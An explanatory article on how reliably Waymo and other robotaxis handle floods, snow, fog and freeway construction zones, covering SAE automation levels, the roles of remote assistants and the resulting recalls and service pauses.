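# How reliable robotaxis are in unpredictable conditions, and what their remote human operators do

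## What a robotaxi is and what "driverless" means

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives. The passenger orders it through a phone app, gets in and rides with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened the first driverless taxi service in 2020 and now runs the largest one in the United States. Tesla, Zoox (owned by Amazon) and several Chinese companies run or plan their own services.

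"Driverless" describes only who is inside the car. SAE International, the engineering association whose vocabulary American regulators use, defines "driverless operation" in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) as the operation of a vehicle that is either empty or carries only people who have no part in driving it. People elsewhere may still help, and every large operator employs some who do. SAE avoids the popular word "autonomous" partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on anyone outside for important functions. SAE prefers the word "cooperative" for vehicles that do.

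### One left turn, step by step

The sensors, computers and software that drive a robotaxi without a person are called its automated driving system, or ADS. Suppose a robotaxi has to turn left at an intersection where the light is green but there is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic goes first.

The ADS starts with raw data from sensors, which typically include cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras pick up color, including the color of traffic lights. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses. Software combines these readings into a single picture of the scene, with the lanes, the state of the traffic light and a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Here the list might include an oncoming car 60 meters away, moving at 15 meters per second (about 34 mph), and a pedestrian standing at the curb of the street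 the taxi is about to enter.

The software then predicts what other road users will do. If the oncoming car holds its speed, it will reach the intersection in 60 ÷ 15 = 4 seconds. But it might slow down or turn, and the pedestrian might wait or step out, so the software has to work with several possible futures, some more likely than others.

The ADS then plans a path. If the turn takes five seconds, starting now would leave the taxi in the way when the oncoming car arrives, so the ADS plans to wait. Suppose the next car is 150 meters away and moving at the same speed. It will arrive in ten seconds, which leaves a margin of five, so the ADS can plan a curve through the gap as long as the pedestrian stays on the curb. Finally, the ADS converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. It repeats this cycle many times a second, so it changes the plan if the pedestrian steps out halfway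 through the turn.

(The numbers are only an illustration, and developers divide up the software in different ways. Some train one neural network to do several of these steps at once.)

SAE International calls this moment-to-moment work the dynamic driving task. It covers steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It doesn't include choosing the destination or the time of the trip.

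Each step relies on the one before. If the software misclassifies a flooded street as merely wet, prediction and planning can both work as intended and the car will still drive into the water. Nothing would prompt the ADS to request help, because its data would show no problem. An error the ADS makes without detecting that it needs help is a silent failure, the hardest kind for a remote worker to correct.

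### What Level 4 promises

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, which differ in who performs the dynamic driving task and who takes responsibility when the system cannot continue.

| Level | Who performs the dynamic driving task | Who responds when the system cannot continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human driver | Human driver | No set limits |
| 1 | Human driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Human driver | Limited conditions |
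| 2 | Human driver, while the system steers and controls speed | Human driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | ADS | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | ADS | ADS | Limited conditions |
| 5 | ADS | ADS | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

Waymo describes its system as Level 4. Two further terms explain what that means.

The "limited conditions" are called the operational design domain, or ODD, which defines the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which an ADS may drive. One ODD might cover a single city's streets day and night but exclude snow. Another might cover a military base in daylight at speeds below 25 mph. Each ADS has only one ODD, which can combine many conditions, and the car has to meet all of them at once. Conditions can change during a trip, as when rain sets in or dirt hides the lane markings, and SAE International leaves it to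 the ADS to determine when a change is serious enough to require a response. A company may also limit the ODD for business reasons, such as leaving out a neighborhood where it expects too little revenue.

When public safety requires it, California regulators can further restrict how many vehicles a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the rules that allow this in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

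When a Level 4 car reaches the edge of its ODD, or when something important breaks, the ADS has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, the car may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, drive itself back to a depot, or stop in its lane. A car stopped in a live lane can therefore be in a minimal risk condition even though it is in the way of traffic and can create new dangers.

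A manufacturer assigns a car's automation level, such as Level 4, according to what it designed the system to do. SAE describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured," and no test or set of tests can conclusively verify them. A car that performs badly does not automatically lose its level. The level indicates who is supposed to handle trouble, but only evidence from the road can show how well the ADS handles it.

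### Three kinds of remote involvement

News reports often use "remote operator" for anyone who works with a robotaxi from a distance. The term covers at least three different jobs, and much of the public argument about whether the cars really drive themselves comes from confusing these jobs.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends the ADS information or advice, and the ADS keeps driving. In one example from SAE International, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car it can proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around unexpected roadworks, and the car follows it while still checking for obstacles itself. The industry consortium AVSC (2023) likewise describes the job as guidance without direct control.

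Remote driving means that a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for the definitions, used an example to distinguish it from remote assistance in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). In her example, a double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car's lane, and the only way past is across a double yellow line. If someone in the operations center uses a joystick to drive the car around it, Wendling said, that is remote driving and the car is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the maneuver, that is remote assistance and the car is Level 4.

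The full definitions are slightly looser than this. They include a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks itself safely at the roadside before a remote driver takes it home. A car can therefore be Level 4 even if a person occasionally drives it remotely, as long as it doesn't rely on that person to reach safety when something goes wrong.

The third job is continuous remote monitoring, in which someone watches one or more cars whether or not anything is wrong. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow vehicles on fixed routes, lists monitoring separately from assistance and driving. The distinction matters a great deal for silent failures, in which the car does not request help, because only a person who is already watching might notice them.

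Waymo says it offers only remote assistance. *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company does not rely on remote drivers, that its remote agents do not continuously monitor cars, and that the ADS can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent, although not every car is on the road at once. Nobody could steer or closely watch that many cars, so the staffing fits Waymo's description, but it does not show how much any one trip depends on an agent's answer.

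California draws the same line between assisting and driving. The January 2026 text of the DMV's rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines a remote assistant as someone who gives the car advice or revised goals and can prompt it to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Anyone who performs part of the dynamic driving task from a distance is a remote driver and needs the right class of license for the vehicle.

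### How large the services are

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars on October 20, 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article relays a report by the news site Semafor, whose sources said the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in late October and aimed to reach a million by the end of December, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). It had already announced the 500,000 figure in March, when it served 10 cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026). Since then, its service area has grown faster than its published ride count.

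Sources differ on how many markets there are. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on September 1, when service began in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. TechCentral.ie counted 15 in late October, as did Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, on November 18. But a CNN story that Scripps News carried around then gave 13. CNN may have used the September count, or the sources may draw the boundaries of an "area" differently.

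Most Waymo rides happen in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That is as much as 70 percent of the national total, which is a little over half a million rides a week. Any national statistic about Waymo therefore largely reflects California's roads and weather.

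The status of the other services is less clear. Liberal.gr reported in March 2026 that Tesla had started a robotaxi service in Austin but lacked the permits for fully driverless operation in California. Zoox planned to start charging for rides within the year, and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide ran paid services outside the United States. Baidu, also Chinese, runs another paid service, called Apollo Go.

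### Three meanings of "reliable"

"Reliable" can mean that a robotaxi rarely crashes, or that it obeys the rules of the road, including temporary ones such as a closed lane or an officer's hand signal. Passengers may mean that it gets them where they are going without becoming stuck. A robotaxi can be reliable in one of these senses but not another, although people tend to assume that they go together, as they roughly do in a good human driver.

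Waymo reports that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (a later section discusses how much such comparisons can show). But on November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction incident involved no collisions or injuries. Potter notes that the company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

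The California DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard." Its January text defines such a hazard as an operating condition that makes a severe injury substantially likely if the cars keep running while officials investigate. The finding doesn't require that anyone has been hurt, so it doesn't contradict the crash record.

Finishing the trip can conflict with both of the other aims. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely hit anything, but it will strand its passengers and may block the street. San Francisco officials have complained that police officers or firefighters occasionally had to deal with stuck Waymo cars, according to Liberal.gr. In Wendling's example of the double-parked vehicle, a car that never crosses a double yellow line obeys the rule but stays stuck behind the vehicle.

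Remote assistance exists mainly to get trips moving again, and this can lead a car to break traffic rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped, as Texas law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote agent a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No." The car broke the law by driving on past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, some before the Waymo and some after. Nobody crashed, and the car did well by two of the three meanings.

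## Rain, fog, snow and floodwater

Bad weather degrades a robotaxi's sensor data and reduces its tires' grip on the road. Up to a point, the ADS can compensate for both by slowing down, but slowing down does not make deep floodwater safe to enter. In April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater, slowed and still drove into it.

### How weather affects the sensors

Fog is especially hard on lidar. The sensor sends out a pulse of laser light and times the reflection, so the light has to cross the fog twice. Water droplets scatter light out of the beam and absorb a little of it, and each meter of fog removes the same fraction of whatever light remains. The share that survives a round trip to an object at distance R is therefore

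exp(−2αR)

where α, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly the fog removes light per meter. The 2 accounts for the return trip.

Suppose the fog is so thick that a person can see only 50 meters. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance over which the air removes 95 percent of a beam of light, which makes α about 3 divided by the visibility, or 0.06 per meter here. For an object 50 meters away, the formula gives exp(−2 × 0.06 × 50) = exp(−6), or about 0.25 percent, because five percent of the light reaches the object and five percent of that makes it back. Fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and lidar light, so human visibility figures work roughly for lidar too.

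| Visibility | α (per meter) | Light left after a round trip to 10 m | To 25 m | To 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m (dense fog) | 0.06 | 30% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 200 m (fog) | 0.015 | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 1,000 m (mist or heavy rain) | 0.003 | 94% | 86% | 74% |

The table doesn't account for reflections also getting weaker with distance in clear air. An object scatters the pulse in many directions, so the part that returns to the sensor falls roughly with the square of the distance. In the densest fog in the table, a reflection from 50 meters is about 120 times weaker than one from 10 meters because of the fog and another 25 times weaker because of the distance, or about 3,000 times weaker in total. Lidar receivers can detect very faint reflections, so a shiny road sign may still register at 50 meters when a person in a dark coat does not.

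Fog droplets near the car also reflect part of the pulse straight back, so the sensor may record a point where there is nothing solid. Snowflakes and the spray behind a truck do the same. Software can filter out many of these points, for example by keeping only the last reflection from each pulse or by dropping points that vanish from one scan to the next. The filter needs careful tuning to remove enough false points that the car doesn't brake for nothing, without also removing small real objects.

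Rain usually blocks less lidar light than fog does, because the same amount of water forms fewer, larger drops. Drops on the sensor's window and water on the road can matter more than the blocked light. Wet asphalt acts a little like a mirror, reflecting the pulse onward instead of back to the car.

Cameras have an advantage in fog because light from an object crosses it only once, but the fog also scatters other light into the lens, which washes out the image. At the limit of visibility, an object keeps only about 5 percent of its contrast with the background. A raindrop on the lens blurs part of the picture, and ice or road grime can cover all of it. Losing a camera is serious because neither lidar nor radar can detect the color of a traffic light. After a Waymo car ran a red light in Dallas in May 2026, the company said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, according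 to FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. That explanation did not mention weather, but fog or a dirty lens could dim a light in the same way.

Radar is the sensor that bad weather affects least. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimeters long, which pass almost unaffected through fog because the droplets are much smaller. Raindrops can be a few millimeters across, so heavy rain weakens and clutters the signal somewhat. Radar's main weakness is that it resolves little detail. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With an antenna 10 centimeters wide, the beam is about 2 meters across at a distance of 50 meters, while a lidar beam one tenth of a degree wide covers about 9 centimeters. The radar echo from a pedestrian standing beside a parked van can therefore merge with the van's. Radar is more likely to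 separate the two if the pedestrian is walking, because it measures speed directly.

Imaging radar combines many small antennas so that they work as one wide antenna, which gives a sharper picture. The sixth generation of Waymo's ADS uses it with 17-megapixel cameras that have built-in cleaning systems, and with a lidar redesigned to see through heavy road spray (Waymo, 2026). When rain or dirt limits a camera, lidar and radar are supposed to fill in, which makes sense because the sensors have different weaknesses. But Waymo's description gives no detection distances for rain, fog or snow, so readers can't tell how heavy the rain must be before the system misses a pedestrian 50 meters ahead.

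### Stopping on a slippery road

Detecting an object helps only if the car can stop or steer around it in time. To stop, the car has to lose its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The greatest braking force that the tires can apply on a level road is μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 meters per second squared) and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes the grip between tire and road. Over a distance d, that force removes energy equal to μmgd. Setting the two equal gives the braking distance:

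d = v²/(2μg)

Mass cancels out of the formula for braking distance, so a heavy van and a small car need the same distance to brake from the same speed if their tires grip equally well. Better software cannot shorten this distance, but it can start the braking sooner.

A car braking from 40 mph (about 17.9 meters per second) needs about 23 meters to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7, and about 82 meters on a snowy or icy road with a μ of 0.2. Every half second of delay before the brakes take hold adds about 9 meters.

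Poor visibility and poor grip are more dangerous together. Suppose the sensors can reliably pick out a person only 50 meters ahead. A car braking from 40 mph on dry asphalt can stop well within that distance, but on the slippery road it would need more than 80 meters. To stop within 50 meters, it would have to drive no faster than about 31 mph, and slower still to allow for reaction time. The car would also be less able to swerve, because braking and steering use the same limited grip.

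It is hard to estimate a road's grip, μ, in advance. Grip is easiest to measure when the tires begin to slip, but by then the car may already be going too fast, and a thin layer of ice can look like wet asphalt. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. The cars also share their measurements with the rest of the fleet in the same city. If one robotaxi slips on a frozen bridge, the next could therefore approach it slowly, which is an advantage over a human driver who has to discover the ice alone.

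### The San Antonio flood

On April 20, 2026, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, the city's third-wettest April day on record. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, both marked as a "considerable" threat, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. That day an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports. Nobody was hurt. This was the second recent case in San Antonio of a Waymo car having trouble with floodwater, according to a news report in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*.

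Waymo's recall filing gives the most precise account of the car's behavior. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which the manufacturer sends to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For robotaxis, the remedy is often a software update that doesn't require taking the car to a garage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed."

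Unlike the software in the earlier example, which mistook deep water for a wet road, the ADS in San Antonio detected the hazard, but its planning software slowed the car when it should have stopped it. According to the filing, the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The filing does not mention a help request, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

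Slowing down helps in most bad weather, as the braking formula shows, but it does not keep a car from floating. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. One that weighs 2.2 metric tons and covers about 9 square meters floats once the water rises roughly 25 centimeters above its underside, provided the body stays watertight. Before then, the water already carries part of the car's weight, so the tires press less firmly on the road and lose grip just as the current starts to push the car sideways.

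The word "potentially" in Waymo's account is important because an ADS may detect water ahead but be unable to measure its depth. Cameras and lidar mostly pick up the surface of muddy water. A detailed map of the road's height could help estimate the depth, but it would not show whether the flood had washed away the pavement. Whether the car should stop therefore depends on the chance that the water is too deep and on how bad each mistake would be. If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for a puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 1 in 1,000.

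If a robotaxi stops on a 40 mph road, another car could hit it from behind. That might be why the defect appeared on faster roads, although the filing doesn't include a reason. If there is room, the robotaxi can avoid both the floodwater and a rear-end collision by turning around or pulling off the road before it reaches the water.

The recall covered all 3,791 driverless-capable cars running the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's ADS. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It restricted their operation on April 20, the day of the flood, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. Because Waymo owned all the cars, it had no customers to notify.

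For this interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the ODD, the limits on where and when its cars could drive. The new limits excluded more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The filing describes no change to what a car does once it has detected water, so the remedy offered no further protection to a car that reached a flood within the new limits.

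Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA replied on May 11. The agency required an amended report describing the remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). San Antonio went without service for weeks, the longest shutdown in Waymo's history. By May 13 the cars were driving there again but not yet picking up passengers, according to The Washington Times (2026).

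### Pausing before the flood, and after it

Keeping cars away from floods works only if the company knows early enough where and when the roads will flood. Waymo uses official alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for storms (Quartz, 2026). On May 20, a month after San Antonio, heavy rain hit Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Midtown before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. The car stood there for about an hour.

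Flooding also affected a Waymo with a passenger the same day. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, said the car she was riding in drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather.

Waymo took its cars off Atlanta's streets. By Friday, May 22, it had also suspended service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, this time because of the weather forecast. The Texas pause covered ordinary streets as well as highways, while the recall named only faster roads. Waymo also paused service in Nashville, for a total of six cities. When AccuWeather reported the pauses, it noted that Waymo had already resumed service in some of the cities.

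Waymo has paused service in San Francisco both in response to a flood warning and after cars were already in trouble. On Christmas Day 2025, it suspended Bay Area rides because of a flash flood warning, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*. On November 18, 2026, it kept running until about 11 a.m., by which time several cars were in trouble. One blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole streets, and another sat disabled in the water on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Videos in Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) show a car standing in a flooded crosswalk while traffic steers around it. Another car idled in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside.

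Engadget suggests that the cars either could not drive through the water or avoided it. If they avoided it, they did the opposite of the San Antonio car, which is arguably an improvement. It is hard to tell without examining each car, because water damage can also stop a vehicle. Either way, a robotaxi stopped at a flooded intersection obstructs the road when emergency crews may need it.

The following week, with more storms and unusually high tides on the way, Waymo acted earlier. It talked with the city for several days, then stopped service at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Seven months after San Antonio, Waymo was still handling severe floods by taking its whole Bay Area fleet off the road. The company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews and essential city work.

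### Driverless service in snow

Snow combines most of the difficulties above. Flakes scatter lidar light, slush covers sensors, and the tires have little grip. Snow also hides lane markings, and plowed snowbanks can narrow a street until it no longer matches the car's map. An ADS then has to infer the lanes from other evidence, such as where other vehicles are driving.

Denver is the one city with heavy snowfall where Waymo has opened public service. It averages about 56 inches of snow a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, while Nashville, previously the coldest city on Waymo's map, gets less than five. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reports that the service began in September 2026 across 60 square miles, with riders drawn from a sign-up list. Waymo did not say at the launch whether the cars would drive in snow.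 In late November the Los Angeles Times reported that the company was still testing its vehicles in winter conditions. The Denver launch is therefore not yet evidence that Waymo runs driverless service in snowstorms.

The previous winter in Denver was warm and dry, and Waymo's test cars there still had people in the driver's seat, according to Fish (2026) in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*. Waymo therefore got less practice in the city than it might have hoped for, but it argues that this matters little because what one car learns elsewhere benefits the whole fleet. In March, it released footage from six snowy locations. Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, points out that the Philadelphia clip shows a freshly plowed street with a light dusting, while the cars in New York, Denver and Detroit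 faced tougher conditions.

Waymo has far less experience of snow than of dry roads, though lessons about snow probably carry over at least partly from one city to another. By October 2025 it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that snow often makes up less than 5 percent of the company's driving data, and some rarer conditions a fraction of a percent. Waymo supplements this data with simulation and with tests on closed courses, where engineers can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. These methods let the company practice rare events repeatedly, but the realism of a simulated skid depends on how accurately the software models the tire and the ice.

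How well a Waymo car handles winter also depends on which generation of the driving system it uses. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* describes the fifth generation as able to handle cold weather and light snow, while Waymo is designing and testing the sixth, which runs on its Ojai van, for severe winters. In Detroit, the company began testing without a person at the wheel in October 2026, with rides only for employees at first. It has not given a date for public service. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, expects limited rides by the end of the year and a wider opening early in 2027, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026).

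A robotaxi fleet that drives well on snow could still offer poor service if too many cars are waiting to charge or cannot reach the curb. A snowbank may block the spot where a passenger wants to get out, so riders can tap a "pull ahead" button or ask support staff to move the drop-off point. Waymo is also adjusting when it charges its electric cars in freezing weather.

Waymo says it sets clear guidelines for when to suspend rides in each city, based on local conditions, but its all-weather post gives no thresholds, such as a depth of snow or a level of grip. The Next Web reports that the cars are designed to come to a safe stop if conditions deteriorate, and compares this to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. Stopping works for a short squall, but snow can lie on a street for days, and a parked robotaxi may be in the plow's way.

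In the European Union, regulators approve the weather in which a car may drive as part of its operational design domain (ODD), and the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the limit of that weather. Waymo will face this requirement in Munich, where it hopes to start service in late 2027. If the weather limit were published, passengers and city officials would know in advance what to expect, which they cannot learn from a company's internal guidelines.

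### What a pause costs

The safety case for pausing service is strong. If 2 percent of a fleet's miles fell in storms, and each of those miles were ten times as dangerous as a normal one, storms would account for about 17 percent of the fleet's expected accidents. The company could avoid those accidents by giving up 2 percent of its driving. These numbers are hypothetical, but the reasoning holds whenever the risk is concentrated in a few bad days. Pauses also make a fleet's crash rate look better than it would be in all weather, which complicates comparisons with human drivers.

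If the storms take up the same 2 percent of the year, the service is down for about seven days. It is available the other 98 percent of the time, but on those seven days everyone in the city loses it at once. Waymo acknowledges in its post on winter driving that this is when people need reliable transportation most. Some will stay at home, as San Francisco's mayor urged in November. Others will travel with a human driver through the same storm, so pausing the service moves part of the risk to other cars.

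The company also has to decide how early to act. Pausing for every threatening forecast will strand riders on days when the streets stay dry, but waiting for an official warning may be too late, as in Atlanta. The company can keep more of the service running by closing only the roads that are likely to flood, but it has to predict well where the water will collect. A pause that begins in the middle of a storm doesn't take effect immediately, because cars carrying passengers still have to finish their trips or find somewhere to stop.

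## Construction zones, closed lanes and objects in the road

Robotaxi companies get less warning of roadworks than of most storms, because a crew can close a freeway lane in minutes and reopen it before morning. Between April and November 2026, Waymo reported 24 cases in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones or closed freeway lanes. The company updated its software after the first 13, returned to the freeways and then reported 11 more.

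### Why a closed lane is hard to recognize

Waymo's cars compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map that the company prepares in advance. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that a sudden change to the road creates a mismatch between the two. Much of the scene may still match the map, including the painted lines and the smooth pavement. A few cones may be the only evidence that the lane is closed, so the ADS has to give them more weight than everything else.

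Highway agencies announce many closures in advance, and a company can add these to its map. But a crew may start late, finish early or close a different lane from the one scheduled. Lanes, cones and signs can also change quickly, as Knutsson stresses in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

A cone's meaning depends on the cones around it. A diagonal row marks where drivers must merge. A straight row separates an open lane from a closed one, but a single cone doesn't show which side is closed. A cone on the shoulder may be left over from last night's work, and a gap in a row may be an entrance for construction trucks.

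Cones also leave plenty of room for a car to drive between them. The usual American guideline allows cones along a closed lane to be spaced, in feet, up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph freeway that is 130 feet, or about 40 meters, and a robotaxi is only about 5 meters long. If the planning software mainly prioritizes free space, it can rank the closed lane as the best one, because that lane is empty while the open lanes are full of merging traffic.

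Workers may also use hand signals. According to Infobae, transport unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, because eye contact with a driver often prevents accidents.

Even an ADS that recognizes a closure has to rank it against other dangers. Suppose a truck drifts toward a robotaxi that is driving beside a row of cones. The planning software can keep the car next to the truck or move it between the cones. Say it scores the danger from the truck as 10 and the danger of driving in a closed lane as 100, and multiplies the 100 by p, its estimate of the probability that the lane really is closed. The car moves over if

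100p < 10

which means whenever p is below 10 percent. If the ADS recognizes the closure and estimates p at 95 percent, the car stays where it is. If it mistakes the cones for leftovers and estimates p at 5 percent, the car drives into the closed lane. But if the developers had scored the closed lane as 8 instead of 100, the car would move over even when p was 100 percent.

A real planner weighs many more factors, and developers can change how much each one counts. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive so that the cars would drive more confidently. Such a change could affect how a car ranks a closed lane, although Waymo did not list it in its June and July recall filings as a cause of the freeway incidents.

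### The entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first 13 cases, which includes both kinds of error, failed recognition and wrong ranking. The first six cases happened in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars did not recognize signs that closed a freeway ramp, and they drove past the signs into construction zones.

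Highway crews had planned these Phoenix closures, so Waymo might have kept its cars away by making better use of closure schedules, even if the cars could not read the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the cases on April 20, the day of the San Antonio flood. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

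On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo says the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. In the truck example, p was too low if the ADS failed to recognize the zone, and the score for the closed lane was too low if its priorities were wrong. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cars made each error.

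The Phoenix entries were silent failures because the cars did not recognize the closures. The Bay Area entries probably were too, because a car that ranks the closed lane as its best option already has a plan and is unlikely to request help, even if the ADS has detected the cones. Waymo's filing mentions no help request in any of the 13 cases.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a robotaxi from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when it sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Slade remembered construction signs, flashing lights and lanes that merged or disappeared, and said the car sped up. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighborhood. This may have been one of the seven cars from May 18, but the article gives no exact date.

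Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. This is a weakness of running the same software in every car, because if one car misinterprets a closure, the next may well do the same. The fleet's advantage over human drivers is that the company can block a road on every car's map as soon as it learns of the first mistake. But it may not learn of a silent failure until other cars have repeated it.

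### The June recall and its remedy

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation ADS, which were all the cars then able to drive on freeways without a person inside. The version of the filing that NHTSA received on June 17 described the remedy only in general terms, as software improvements and additional operational protocols.

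Waymo said in an amended filing on July 2 that the new software recognizes freeway construction zones better and ranks them higher relative to other freeway hazards. These changes address both of the causes Waymo had named. The car also slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which helps even if it entered by mistake. A car that slows from 65 to 25 mph, for example, loses about 85 percent of its kinetic energy, which could decide whether a worker survives a collision.

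The remedy also included operational changes to help keep cars out of planned construction zones, and what Waymo calls "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter one anyway. The filing does not specify what remote agents can now do, but they might advise such a car to wait or suggest a way out. The wording describes help after a car enters a zone, not a way for agents to keep it out.

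At freeway speed, a remote agent would find it very difficult to stop a car from entering a construction zone or closed lane. If the agent needed ten seconds to assess the scene and respond, a car at 65 mph would travel about 290 meters in that time. A car at 25 mph would travel about 110 meters, which gives the agent more time to help. Infobae notes that remote help is not always enough when conditions change abruptly on a fast road. Unless agents watch the cars continuously, the added capability depends on the ADS detecting that something is wrong.

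Waymo began installing the update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29. It is difficult to establish in so short a time that a rare error has become much rarer. Suppose Waymo wanted to be 95 percent confident that its cars would enter fewer than one in every 1,000 closed lanes they met. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of handling n closures without a mistake would be

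0.999ⁿ

which falls below 5 percent when n reaches about 3,000. The cars would therefore have to handle about 3,000 closures in a row correctly.

Waymo could have tested the software before June 16, and a simulator can run thousands of closures overnight. But simulated closures help only if they include cone arrangements like those the cars will encounter on real roads.

### Eleven more entries

By September, Waymo was confident enough to extend its freeway service to Austin. Between October 1 and November 6, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, according to the filing for a new recall (26E086) quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes." Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

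Wilkins calls the November 6 change a software update, while Infobae describes it as a change to where the cars could operate (their ODD). Infobae's description better fits the aim of reducing exposure. As with Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads, a narrower ODD does not help a car that meets the hazard unexpectedly.

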